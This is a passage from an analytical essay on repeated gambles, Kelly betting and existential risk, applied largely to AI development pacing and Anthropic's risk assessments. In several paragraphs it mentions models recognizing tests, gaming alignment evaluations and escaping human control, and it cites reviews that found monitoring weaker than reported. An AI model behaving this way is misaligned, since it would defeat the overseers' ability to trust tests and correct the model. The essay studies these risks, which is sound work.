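A patient has a risky operation once, but a player in Cowen's double-or-nothing game faces another round after every win. People who would gamble with civilization tend to compare the gamble to the operation, while people who refuse tend to compare it to the game. A 10% risk of ruin leaves a 90% chance of survival if it is taken once, but only about 4% if it is taken every decade for three centuries.

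State risk grows with time, as in the timing models, while transition risk grows with the number of dangerous transitions people make. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk". The philosopher Toby Ord uses the newer name, "transition risk", in *The Precipice*.

Countries that keep nuclear missiles ready to fire run a state risk. A project to cool the planet by altering the atmosphere would carry a transition risk, because it might end the danger from climate change or go badly wrong. Postponing the project for a year wouldn't make it more likely to go wrong, but it would add a year of exposure to a warming climate.

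### Risks that pile up and risks that fade

If the risk of ruin is a constant 1% a year, the chance of ruin is 33% within 40 years and 63% within a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 40% and 100%, which is too high because the risk in year 50 only matters if civilization has survived until then.

If the hazard falls fast enough, civilization can survive indefinitely. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each period after that. The chance of surviving forever is

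0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which settles at about 81%. Most of the danger comes in the first three periods.

A slower fall isn't enough. Suppose the risk is 1/10 in the first period, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving n periods is then

9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × … = 9/(9 + n),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance is one half after nine periods and about 8% after 100, and it keeps falling toward zero even though each period is safer than the last.

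The halving risks sum to 0.2, while the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 and so on grows without limit. As long as no single period makes ruin certain, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if the risks have a finite sum. When the hazard acts continuously and totals X over all time, that chance is e^(−X).

Taleb and colleagues advised treating any real risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That is correct for a risk that people run repeatedly without reducing it, but a civilization can have a long future without reaching zero risk, provided it becomes safer quickly enough.

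### One large risk against many small ones

Suppose a civilization faces a 1% hazard every year, and can end it permanently by taking a single 10% risk of extinction. If it takes the risk, its chance of survival is 90% over any period. If it stays put, its chance of surviving n years is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 90% when

n = ln 0.9 / ln 0.99,

or about ten and a half years. Over any longer horizon, the gamble gives better odds. After 40 years the comparison is 90% against 67%, and after a century it is 90% against 37%.

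Someone who cares only about the next decade should refuse the gamble, while someone who cares about the next thousand years should take it if the only alternative is to remain in the current situation forever. This reverses the usual association of caution with concern for the distant future. If people can make the gamble safer by waiting, they also have to decide when to take it.

The ten and a half years depend heavily on how large the yearly hazard is and how much of it the gamble removes:

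| Yearly hazard now | Yearly hazard after a successful gamble | Years before a 10% gamble pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 10.5 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 21 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 104 |
| 0.1% | none | 105 |

Natural dangers alone could hardly justify such a gamble. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural catastrophes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the cumulative risk would take more than 90,000 years to reach the 10% risked in the gamble. The argument therefore relies on human-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, for which there is no long record to base estimates on.

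### Whether this gamble is the last

A *high-variance strategy* widens the spread between very good and very bad outcomes. An AI company might follow one by handing its safety research to a powerful system it hasn't finished testing, hoping the system will work out how to make all later systems safe. If this succeeds, the company takes a transition risk only once. But it may get only one generation of systems working safely, and then face the same decision about the next.

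Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and each carries a 10% risk of extinction. After twenty years the chance of survival is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Declining every gamble and facing a 1% yearly risk instead would have given about 82%. Even if each successful gamble removes all other danger until the next one, the gambles must be more than about ten and a half years apart to give better odds of survival than declining them.

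Most real proposals probably fall somewhere between a gamble that ends the danger and one that settles nothing. Let q be the chance that a successful gamble ends the danger for good, and suppose that otherwise people have to gamble again at the same 10% risk. Let V be the chance that they eventually reach safety. Each attempt either reaches safety, puts them back where they started or kills them, so

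V = 0.9q + 0.9(1 − q)V,

which gives V = 0.9q/(0.1 + 0.9q).

| Chance that a success ends the danger | Chance of ever reaching safety |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 8% |

A strategy can therefore be worth taking even if it has only a 50% chance of being the last gamble. If the chance is only 5%, the strategy is a slow version of Cowen's game. Anyone proposing such a strategy ought to explain why success would end the danger. One company's success wouldn't end it if a rival could build an equally dangerous system the following year. The people who want to take each gamble also have a motive to describe it as the last.

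Repeated gambles needn't be fatal if what people learn from one generation of systems protects them from the next. If the first generation carries a 10% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is the 81% calculated above. The risk will fall this way only if safety methods also work on stronger systems. A method that fixes only the current system's faults doesn't reduce the risk from the next one.

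### When nobody knows the risk

Multiplying survival chances in this way assumes that the rounds are independent once the risk in each round is known. When people are unsure of the risk, the same uncertainty affects every round, so the rounds are not independent from their point of view.

Suppose people's best estimate of the risk per round is 10%, but the true figure could be much lower or higher. A *Beta(1,9) distribution* is one way to represent this uncertainty. It gives a risk of p a weight proportional to (1 − p)⁸, so lower risks are more likely, and the average is 10%. Under this distribution, the true risk has a 37% chance of being below 5% and a 13% chance of being above 20%.

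If the risk were known to be exactly 10%, the chance of surviving 100 rounds would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. With the uncertainty, it is the average of (1 − p)^100 over all the possible values of p. For n rounds, that average is

∫ (1 − p)ⁿ × 9(1 − p)⁸ dp = 9/(9 + n),

with p running from 0 to 1. For 100 rounds, this gives about 8%, roughly 3,000 times the figure for a known risk.

To see why, imagine 1,000 civilizations whose risks follow this distribution. The ones with high risks die out early, so the roughly 83 that remain after 100 rounds have an average risk of only 0.9% per round. If all 1,000 had faced a risk of exactly 10%, probably none would be left.

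The formula is the same as for the risks of 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. Although each civilization's own risk stays constant, surviving is evidence that it is low, so a reasonable estimate falls after every round, reaching 1% after 90 rounds. The chance of surviving forever is still zero, because the distribution gives no weight to a risk of exactly zero. If there were a 20% chance that the game was perfectly safe, the chance of survival would never drop below 20%.

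Uncertainty about the size of a risk makes no difference to a gamble taken once, because only the average risk counts. When the risk is repeated, uncertainty improves the odds of surviving every round. This can weaken the case for taking a single large risk to escape a yearly hazard, though the effect may be small. Suppose the yearly hazard is uncertain, with an average of 1% and a distribution of the same shape. The chance of surviving a century without gambling rises from 37% to about 50%. But the 10% gamble becomes the better choice only slightly later, after 11 years instead of ten and a half, because most of the extra chance of survival comes long after that.

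Surviving earlier rounds is evidence about the next one only if it resembles them. Fifty harmless rounds would lower the estimated risk of another round of the same kind from 10% to 1.7%, but fifty harmless generations of weak AI systems would be weak evidence about the first system able to act against its makers.

Survival is also hard to interpret as evidence, because every civilization that looks back sees an unbroken record, however lucky it was. The calculation above allows for luck by comparing how likely survival was at each level of risk. But some people think one's own survival should not count as evidence at all, because nobody could have observed the alternative. This dispute does not affect evidence from events such as near misses and the extinctions of other species, because people could observe whether or not they happened. The estimate of 1 in 870,000 draws partly on how long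 other mammals have typically survived.

### Growing out of danger

Changes in technology and wealth can also change a hazard. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner of the investment firm Situational Awareness study this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the December 2025 version, which they revised in January 2026, they conclude that the growth rate of technology that minimizes total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high." Their 2024 draft sets out the basic reasoning.

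It begins with state risk alone, where each level of technology carries its own yearly hazard and a civilization passes through the levels in order. The risk at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Moving faster shortens the time at every level, so it lowers the total risk.

Suppose a civilization has to pass through 50 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and then 50 years at 0.5% a year, after which it is safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.3, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.3), or 74%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.15, and the chance of survival is 86%. People living through it might well believe that the faster progress was endangering them, because the hazard would jump to 0.5% 25 years sooner.

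If the yearly hazard never falls far enough for the total hazard over all time to be finite, catastrophe is certain, whether or not growth temporarily speeds up. Stopping progress permanently also makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard then stays at its current level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

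This assumes that every source of risk and safety speeds up together. Suppose instead that safety comes from treaties and institutions that mature at their own pace, so that the hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and there is about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows faster, like (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

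Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safety to keep up mainly because richer people will pay more for it. In their model, new technology raises the hazard, but a planner can lower it by giving up some consumption. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises. As they get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives and the future becomes more valuable, so the planner gives up more and more for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

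Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, the curvature of the utility function. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a roughly constant percentage a year, so its total over time is finite. With log utility (γ = 1), it falls in proportion to 1/t, as in 1/10, 1/11, 1/12, so its total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Faster growth can then bring the catastrophe forward, since a civilization that stayed poor and kept its hazard low might last much longer.

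Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, 2% growth and a hazard that is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures aren't forecasts, and the date when the hazard starts to fall was chosen partly to make the graph clear. But the gain is small for ten years of progress, and a modest direct danger from the leap would cancel it.

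The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to Francis's summary, Thorstad objected that the model made consumption the source of danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model lets technology raise the hazard directly, and they think it withstands the criticism. But it still assumes that people can always become safer without consuming less than before, by spending the gains from new technology on safety. It also assumes that governments choose the best policy by their own standards, which other researchers dispute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

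### How fast to cross

Speed affects transition risk differently. If the risk of each discovery doesn't depend on how soon it follows the last, making discoveries faster doesn't change the total risk, which falls only if some discoveries are given up. If discoveries are more dangerous when they come close together, because nobody has time to learn from one before attempting the next, faster growth raises the total risk.

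Growth therefore lowers state risk and may raise transition risk. Suppose the next 50 years of progress would bring a 5% state risk at today's speed, and that the transition risk per discovery rises in proportion to speed. The table adds the two risks together for two possible levels of transition risk:

| Speed of progress | State risk | Total if transition risk is 2% at today's speed | Total if it is 20% at today's speed |
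|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| Today's | 5% | 7% | 25% |
| 1.6 times today's | 3% | 6% | 35% |
| 3 times today's | 2% | 8% | 62% |

The safest speed is about 1.6 times today's in one case and half of today's in the other. Both are positive, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion requires, so that conclusion doesn't show whether the world should speed up or slow down. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) wrongly took the paper to mean that slowing down in a dangerous world usually increases the chance of collapse, which follows only if progress is already slower than the safest speed.

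In the 2024 model, a planner responds to a burst of discoveries with stricter precautions, which can make faster progress safer even when simultaneous experiments are riskier than separate ones. This works because one precaution protects against many experiments at once, as when a city tests its sewage for new diseases. Protective equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself doesn't have this advantage, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula gives too much weight to shared precautions.

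They also point out that governments don't have to speed up or slow down everything together. Encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that makes diseases deadlier may reduce risk more than any change in overall growth. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh similarly suggests that governments ask how each new technology affects the hazard rate as well as productivity.

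The economist Li Gan (2026) applies the distinction to AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Its numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up each month that an AI model runs, and part comes from each advance to a stronger model.

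If safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, stretching the 18 months to 30 by limiting research computing raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models. Delay helps in this model mainly because of what people learn during it. If a laboratory devotes a year of computing to safety research, then follows its original development path while putting all spare computing into safety, the risk falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if the research is about 30% less productive than expected.

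In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything during it, because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory then passes more quickly through the most dangerous stages. This would be an odd reason to support a pause. The result also assumes that moving quickly from one model to the next does not make each advance more dangerous, and Gan warns that it could reverse if that assumption is wrong.

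Gan's scenario also shows that a limit on monthly risk can still allow a high total risk. If the risk stayed at a cap of 4.9% a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The policies Gan studies do far better because their risk is usually well below the cap. A cap on total risk would limit the chance of catastrophe directly.

### A logarithm without log utility

Civilization also faces different risks side by side, and it has to survive all of them. If they are independent, the chance of doing so is the product of the separate chances:

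S = s₁ × s₂ × s₃,

so ln S = ln s₁ + ln s₂ + ln s₃.

Someone who wants the highest chance of survival should therefore maximize a sum of logarithms, even if they have neither log utility nor any aversion to risk. The logarithm appears because survival chances multiply, just as it appears in Kelly betting because returns multiply.

Proportional improvements therefore matter more than percentage points. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that people have a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). The value of reducing one risk also depends on all the others. If humanity has a 10% chance of surviving everything else, removing a 5% risk from asteroids raises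 its overall chance of survival by half a percentage point.

Elga and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed budget among several such risks, assuming that each dollar spent on a given risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. Let s be the present chance of surviving a risk, and a the amount by which the whole budget would raise it. The best plan starts with the risk that has the lowest ratio s/a. Spending on that risk raises its ratio, and once the ratio reaches that of the next risk, the plan funds both.

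Suppose the budget is $100 million and there are three risks:

| | Chance of survival now | Gain from the whole budget | Ratio | Best spending | Chance of survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | $87.5 million | 55% |
| Risk B | 50% | 40 points | 1.25 | $12.5 million | 55% |
| Risk C | 80% | 10 points | 8 | nothing | 80% |

The chance of surviving all three rises from 8% to about 24%. An even split would raise it only to about 18%.

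Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money this way. They asked participants in the United States to imagine running an organization that works to prevent human extinction, with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. Each participant did six problems from a set of 120. In the first experiment, 783 people passed an attention check.

Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when it is split equally. The best allocations averaged 0.83, and participants' averaged 1.03. Participants favoured risks that money could reduce more, but they gave too little weight to how likely humanity already was to survive each risk. A simple model fitted to their choices put only about a quarter as much weight on present survival chances as the model fitted to the best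 allocations, and about four-fifths as much on how much money could help.

Clearer wording didn't fix this. In a second experiment, 797 people saw the same problems described in terms of avoiding disasters, and another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance. Neither group allocated the budget any better, and 59% of those shown the factors failed the attention check. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with the overall chance of catastrophe, so that they don't have to combine the separate risks in their heads.

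The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with policymakers. They also note that real spending usually has diminishing returns. The first million dollars spent on asteroid detection probably achieves more than the hundredth, which is a reason to spread money more widely than the formula implies. A government may therefore be right to divide its budget fairly evenly among several dangers, even though the participants were wrong to do so in the experiment.

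## Whether the stake can be divided and the odds known

A Kelly bettor stakes 20% of the bankroll on the 60% coin because a larger or smaller bet would slow the bankroll's growth. This rule helps only someone who can choose the size of the bet and knows how often the coin lands heads. A civilization deciding whether to build a dangerous technology may not be able to choose how much it stakes, and it may not know the odds.

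### What a loss would take

Scott Alexander wrote that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking 100%. Several of his readers answered that nobody pursues a technology all at once, and that AI research consists of many projects. A chess program, ChatGPT and an image generator were separate bets, and people could look at how each turned out before making the next. On this view, following Kelly's rule means doing some research, seeing how it goes, and doing more if it goes well. The bets can add up to far more than the bankroll as long as no single one is too large. Someone who starts with $25 and stakes 20% on each flip will usually have bet more than $25 in total within six rounds.

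Most technologies, and most AI so far, can be tried on a small scale without staking everything. But in Kelly's formula, f is the share of the bankroll that a loss removes. At a casino, this is the money bet, so a smaller bet risks less. A technology can put far more at risk than people invest in it. One nuclear reactor puts a region at risk, and one vial of a sufficiently contagious virus puts everyone at risk. If a single copy of an AI system could disable everyone, running it on one computer would stake everything, however small the project.

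Splitting a gamble into steps doesn't by itself make it safer. Ten steps that each carry a 1% risk of extinction are almost as dangerous as one step that carries a 10% risk. Small steps are safer only if people learn something along the way and stop in time.

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If nine in ten such flaws cause a harmless failure before a fatal one, and people stop when they see it, the risk falls to 1%. If only one in ten gives such a warning, the risk falls to 9%. If nine in ten give a warning but people ignore half of the warnings, the risk falls to 5.5%. Alexander and his critics could agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about how often a dangerous AI would fail harmlessly first.

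One reader argued that refusing a technology is the real 100% bet, because research comes in degrees but refusal is absolute. On his view, refusal makes sense only for someone who is certain that the technology will turn out badly. But people turn down other bets without that certainty, and most would refuse a fortune that came with a 10% chance of dying, although they would probably survive and collect it. Refusal can also be partial, because a government can ban one kind of system, or ban it for five years and then reconsider.

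Refusing a technology is also a bet. People lose its benefits for as long as they refuse, and they could lose everything if another danger strikes that the technology would have prevented. But they can usually refuse for a year at a time, which makes refusal easier to divide into smaller bets than adoption.

### Keeping something in reserve

Staged release is the usual way to make a technological bet smaller. A company gives a new drug or car to a few people first, so that a fault hurts only them. This fails if the earliest stage already exposes everyone, and with AI that stage may come before any release, because companies use their models internally first. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, rates catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model as unlikely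 compared with harm from use inside the company. If that is right, slowing the public release would not reduce the larger danger.

Developers can also test a system at each stage and continue only if it passes. That works if behaviour at one stage predicts behaviour at the next. Anthropic lists, among other limits of its own assessment, that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger. Models may also recognize tests more often than the company believes, it says, which would make good behaviour in a test weak evidence about behaviour outside it.

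Some mistakes can be undone. A company can switch off a faulty model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The ability to switch a system off can also disappear gradually. Once hospitals and banks depend on the system, switching it off would itself be a disaster, though nobody decided to make it permanent.

For a civilization, the closest equivalent to holding back part of the stake would be a population that the failure can't reach. Two settlements that each run an independent 10% risk of dying out have only a 1% chance of both dying. But if whatever destroys one always spreads to the other, the chance of losing both rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. An ocean between them might stop a disease that needs a living host, but it wouldn't stop software.

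### Sixty days between generations

The time between stages matters as much as their size, and AI may be shortening it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If each model helps build its successor, a developer could make the next bet before anyone understands the last one.

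In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would, among other things, require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which he said it might lengthen.

He calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate its effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had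 argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and had hoped for an extra year or two. The 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

The 60-day wait might still be worth more than the 126-day figure suggests, because it would let people test the system that is about to speed up research. Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to become possible only once such a system exists. But the wait doesn't shrink the stake, because Anthropic's commitment covers only research aimed at making future models more capable. Employees would remain free to use the new model for other work, so if it could do irreversible harm from inside the company, it could do so on the first day.

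Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. That is some evidence that a pause leads to useful work, though it's unclear from the number how many could have contributed to a catastrophe.

Critics think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models will reach the decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, and Gould and Bostock's model gives less than half of that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, probably under an agreement with China, because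 the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause now and negotiate. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He once described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He thinks the driver has to stop. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs about 30% of the distance it needs at 90, and at 85 it needs about 90%. A driver who can see a little way ahead can go slowly enough to stop within that distance, but no speed is safe for a driver who can't see past the windscreen. Whether a short wait is enough therefore depends on how much developers can learn about their models in that time.

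### The price of a wrong estimate

Gamblers also have to work with odds they can't see clearly. Suppose a bettor believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time when the true figure is 55%. The bettor stakes 20% of the bankroll instead of 10%, and the growth rate is

0.55 ln 1.2 + 0.45 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0001.

Every flip favours the bettor, and the bankroll goes nowhere. The table shows the results of other mistakes about the same coin:

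| Believed chance of heads | Stake | Growth per flip | Median bankroll after 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nothing | none | unchanged |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.38% | 43 times the start |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | 0.50% | 150 times the start |
| 57.5% | 15% | 0.37% | 42 times the start |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | 0.87 times the start |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% | about a ten-millionth of the start |

The curve is almost symmetrical near its peak, so a bettor who stakes 5% too much loses hardly any more growth than one who stakes 5% too little. But a bettor who is far too optimistic loses nearly all of the bankroll, while one who is far too pessimistic stakes nothing and keeps it.

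Even when two stakes give the same growth, the larger one makes the bankroll swing more. For small bets, someone who stakes c times the Kelly fraction has a chance of roughly

(1/2)^(2/c − 1)

of falling to half the starting bankroll at some point. This is about one in eight for the bettor who stakes 5%, or half the Kelly fraction, and about four in five for the bettor who stakes 15%.

Many gamblers therefore bet a fixed part of the Kelly stake, a practice called *fractional Kelly*. The earlier approximation for growth, (2p − 1)f − f²/2, shows what this costs. Put f = c(2p − 1), and the growth rate becomes

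c(2 − c) × (2p − 1)²/2,

where the last factor is the growth at the full Kelly stake. Half Kelly keeps ½ × 1½, or three quarters, of that growth, and double Kelly keeps none. Half Kelly also leaves room for error. A bettor who thinks the edge is twice its true size, and then halves the stake, ends up betting exactly the right amount.

Estimates that are right on average don't solve the problem. Imagine a bettor who plays many coins that all land heads 55% of the time, but who judges half of them to be 60% coins and half to be fair. At full Kelly, the bettor stakes 20% on half the coins and nothing on the others, and the bankroll doesn't grow. At half Kelly, the bettor stakes 10% or nothing and gains about 0.25% a round. The mistakes cancel in the estimates but not in the growth, because the damage from a bet rises with the square of the stake. In general, if m is the true edge and v is the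 average squared error in the estimates of it, the best share of the Kelly stake is about

m²/(m² + v).

When a typical error is as large as the edge, this is one half. Professional investors have good reason to worry about such errors, and harsimony suggests that Kelly's sensitivity to misestimated probabilities may be why it leads to such risky portfolios.

Doubt about the odds isn't by itself a reason to bet less. The growth formula is linear in the probability of winning, so a bettor who thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 50% or 60% chance of winning should treat the chance as 55% and stake the full Kelly fraction of 10%. Half Kelly instead corrects for taking each noisy estimate at face value.

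### Why the best-looking bets disappoint

Choosing among bets makes the errors worse. If someone flips each of 20 fair coins 100 times, the best coin will show about 59 heads by luck alone. A bettor who picks that coin and assumes it lands heads 59% of the time will stake 18% of the bankroll each time and lose about 1.6% per flip. The estimates for the 20 coins were right on average, but the bettor picked the one most likely to be too high.

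Bettors can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for similar bets. Suppose long experience shows that the true chances of heads for such coins cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A record of 60 heads in 100 flips then supports an estimate of only 52%, and the right stake is 4%, rather than the 20% implied by the uncorrected record. Nobody has the long experience needed to make this correction for an unprecedented technology.

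When several actors can each decide to take a gamble, those who most underestimate the risk are the most likely to take it. Suppose ten laboratories independently estimate the risk of launching the same system. The true risk is 10%, their estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and any laboratory will launch if its own estimate is below 3%. Each laboratory has about an 8% chance of underestimating the risk that badly, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 57%.

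### No half bet

A gambler who distrusts an estimate of the odds can halve the stake and keep most of the growth. This isn't possible when the gamble puts everything at stake. A government could toss a coin and launch a dangerous system only on heads, but that would halve the chance of the benefits as well as the chance of extinction. The toss would lose half the gain if launching is worthwhile and keep half the harm if it isn't. Doubt about the odds can therefore only lead the government to launch, not launch, or wait for evidence.

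For a single launch, the relevant risk is the average of the possible risks, and high estimates dominate that average. One of Alexander's readers contrasted a person who thinks the odds of a killer AI are 50-50 with one who thinks they are one in a million. Someone who gives the one-in-a-million figure 90% confidence and the 50% figure 10% faces an average risk of 5%. To get the average below one in a thousand, they would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the high estimate is wrong.

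Real estimates differ about as widely as that example suggests, though they don't all answer the same question. harsimony lists published estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI, with a median of 25%, and a commenter on the same essay puts the chance at 60%. Häggström says only that the present risk is above 10%. In Li Gan's scenario, the risk falls from 75% at full speed to 2% after a year devoted to safety research. Amodei gives no number but thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

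Some of this disagreement is about what people will do. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the people who build and govern AI can change the odds. This makes AI different from a coin toss, and it is a good reason to ask how to build AI as well as whether to. But anyone deciding now still has to forecast how carefully companies and governments will behave, and include that forecast in their estimate of the odds.

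The acceptable risk is uncertain too. In four versions of Jones's model in harsimony's essay, all with the same growth assumptions, the maximum acceptable risk is 8%, 30%, 36% and 52%. At the median risk estimate of 25%, the gamble is acceptable in three of the four versions. It is acceptable in all of them at 5% and in none at 60%. A planner who can't narrow the range of risks therefore can't settle the question by choosing a better utility function, which makes evidence about the risk very valuable.

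### What a test is worth

Suppose a successful launch would make the future 25% better, so the planner will accept a risk of up to 20%, since 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. The system is equally likely to be sound, with a 2% risk of extinction, or flawed, with a 50% risk. The average risk is 26%, so without more evidence the planner refuses. Now suppose a test exists that every sound system passes. Its value depends on how many flawed systems pass as well:

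| Flawed systems that pass | Risk after a pass | Decision after a pass | Gain from testing, as a share of what refusing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | launch | 11% |
| 40% | 16% | launch | 4% |
| 80% | 23% | refuse | none |

Waiting for the test makes sense if the gain in the last column exceeds the loss from delay. If more than 60% of flawed systems pass, the test is worthless, because the planner would refuse even after a pass. In practice, the planner may treat a pass as good news without knowing what share of flawed systems would pass.

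METR's work on Anthropic's models suggests that the odds of catastrophe are hard to know. In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

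This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning matters more than their verdict, since people can learn little about a stronger model from one that is safe because it is weak. So the low risk in July is a poor guide to the risk from the next models, which a waiting period is supposed to make safer.

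METR later looked at a different danger, that AI could take over so much of the research that progress becomes uncontrollable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

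Better access would help, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. A gambler who didn't know a coin's odds would want to flip it a few hundred more times before betting. The equivalent for AI is to study models that can't yet do irreversible harm, and to run tests on deliberately flawed models to estimate how often the tests miss the flaw.

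## Whether there are many bettors or only one

A gambler who knows the exact odds may never get close to the expected value. A car insurer gets close every year, because its customers have accidents separately and the results average out. A civilization that takes one large risk gets a single result, and there may be no others to average it with.

### Sharing after every flip

With the earlier +50%/−40% coin, a lone player loses about 5% a round over time, while the average over all possible results grows by 5% a round. Peters's *For to withhold is to perish* describes how players can capture some of that growth. Each round, two players flip their own coins, then pool their money and split it equally.

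If both start a round with $100, they end it with $150 each a quarter of the time, $60 each a quarter of the time and $105 each the other half of the time. Their growth rate is

¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002,

a loss of only 0.2% a round. A third player turns the loss into a gain.

| Players who pool | Growth per round, over time | $100 after 100 rounds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about −5% | 52 cents |
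| 2 | about −0.2% | about $82 |
| 3 | about 1.6% | about $480 |
| 10 | about 4.0% | about $5,100 |
| no limit | 5% | about $13,150 |

Sharing helps only because it makes the swings in each player's wealth smaller, not because anyone gets better at predicting coins. The players have to share after every round, because two people who flip alone for 100 rounds and pool their money at the end will usually be splitting two very small sums.

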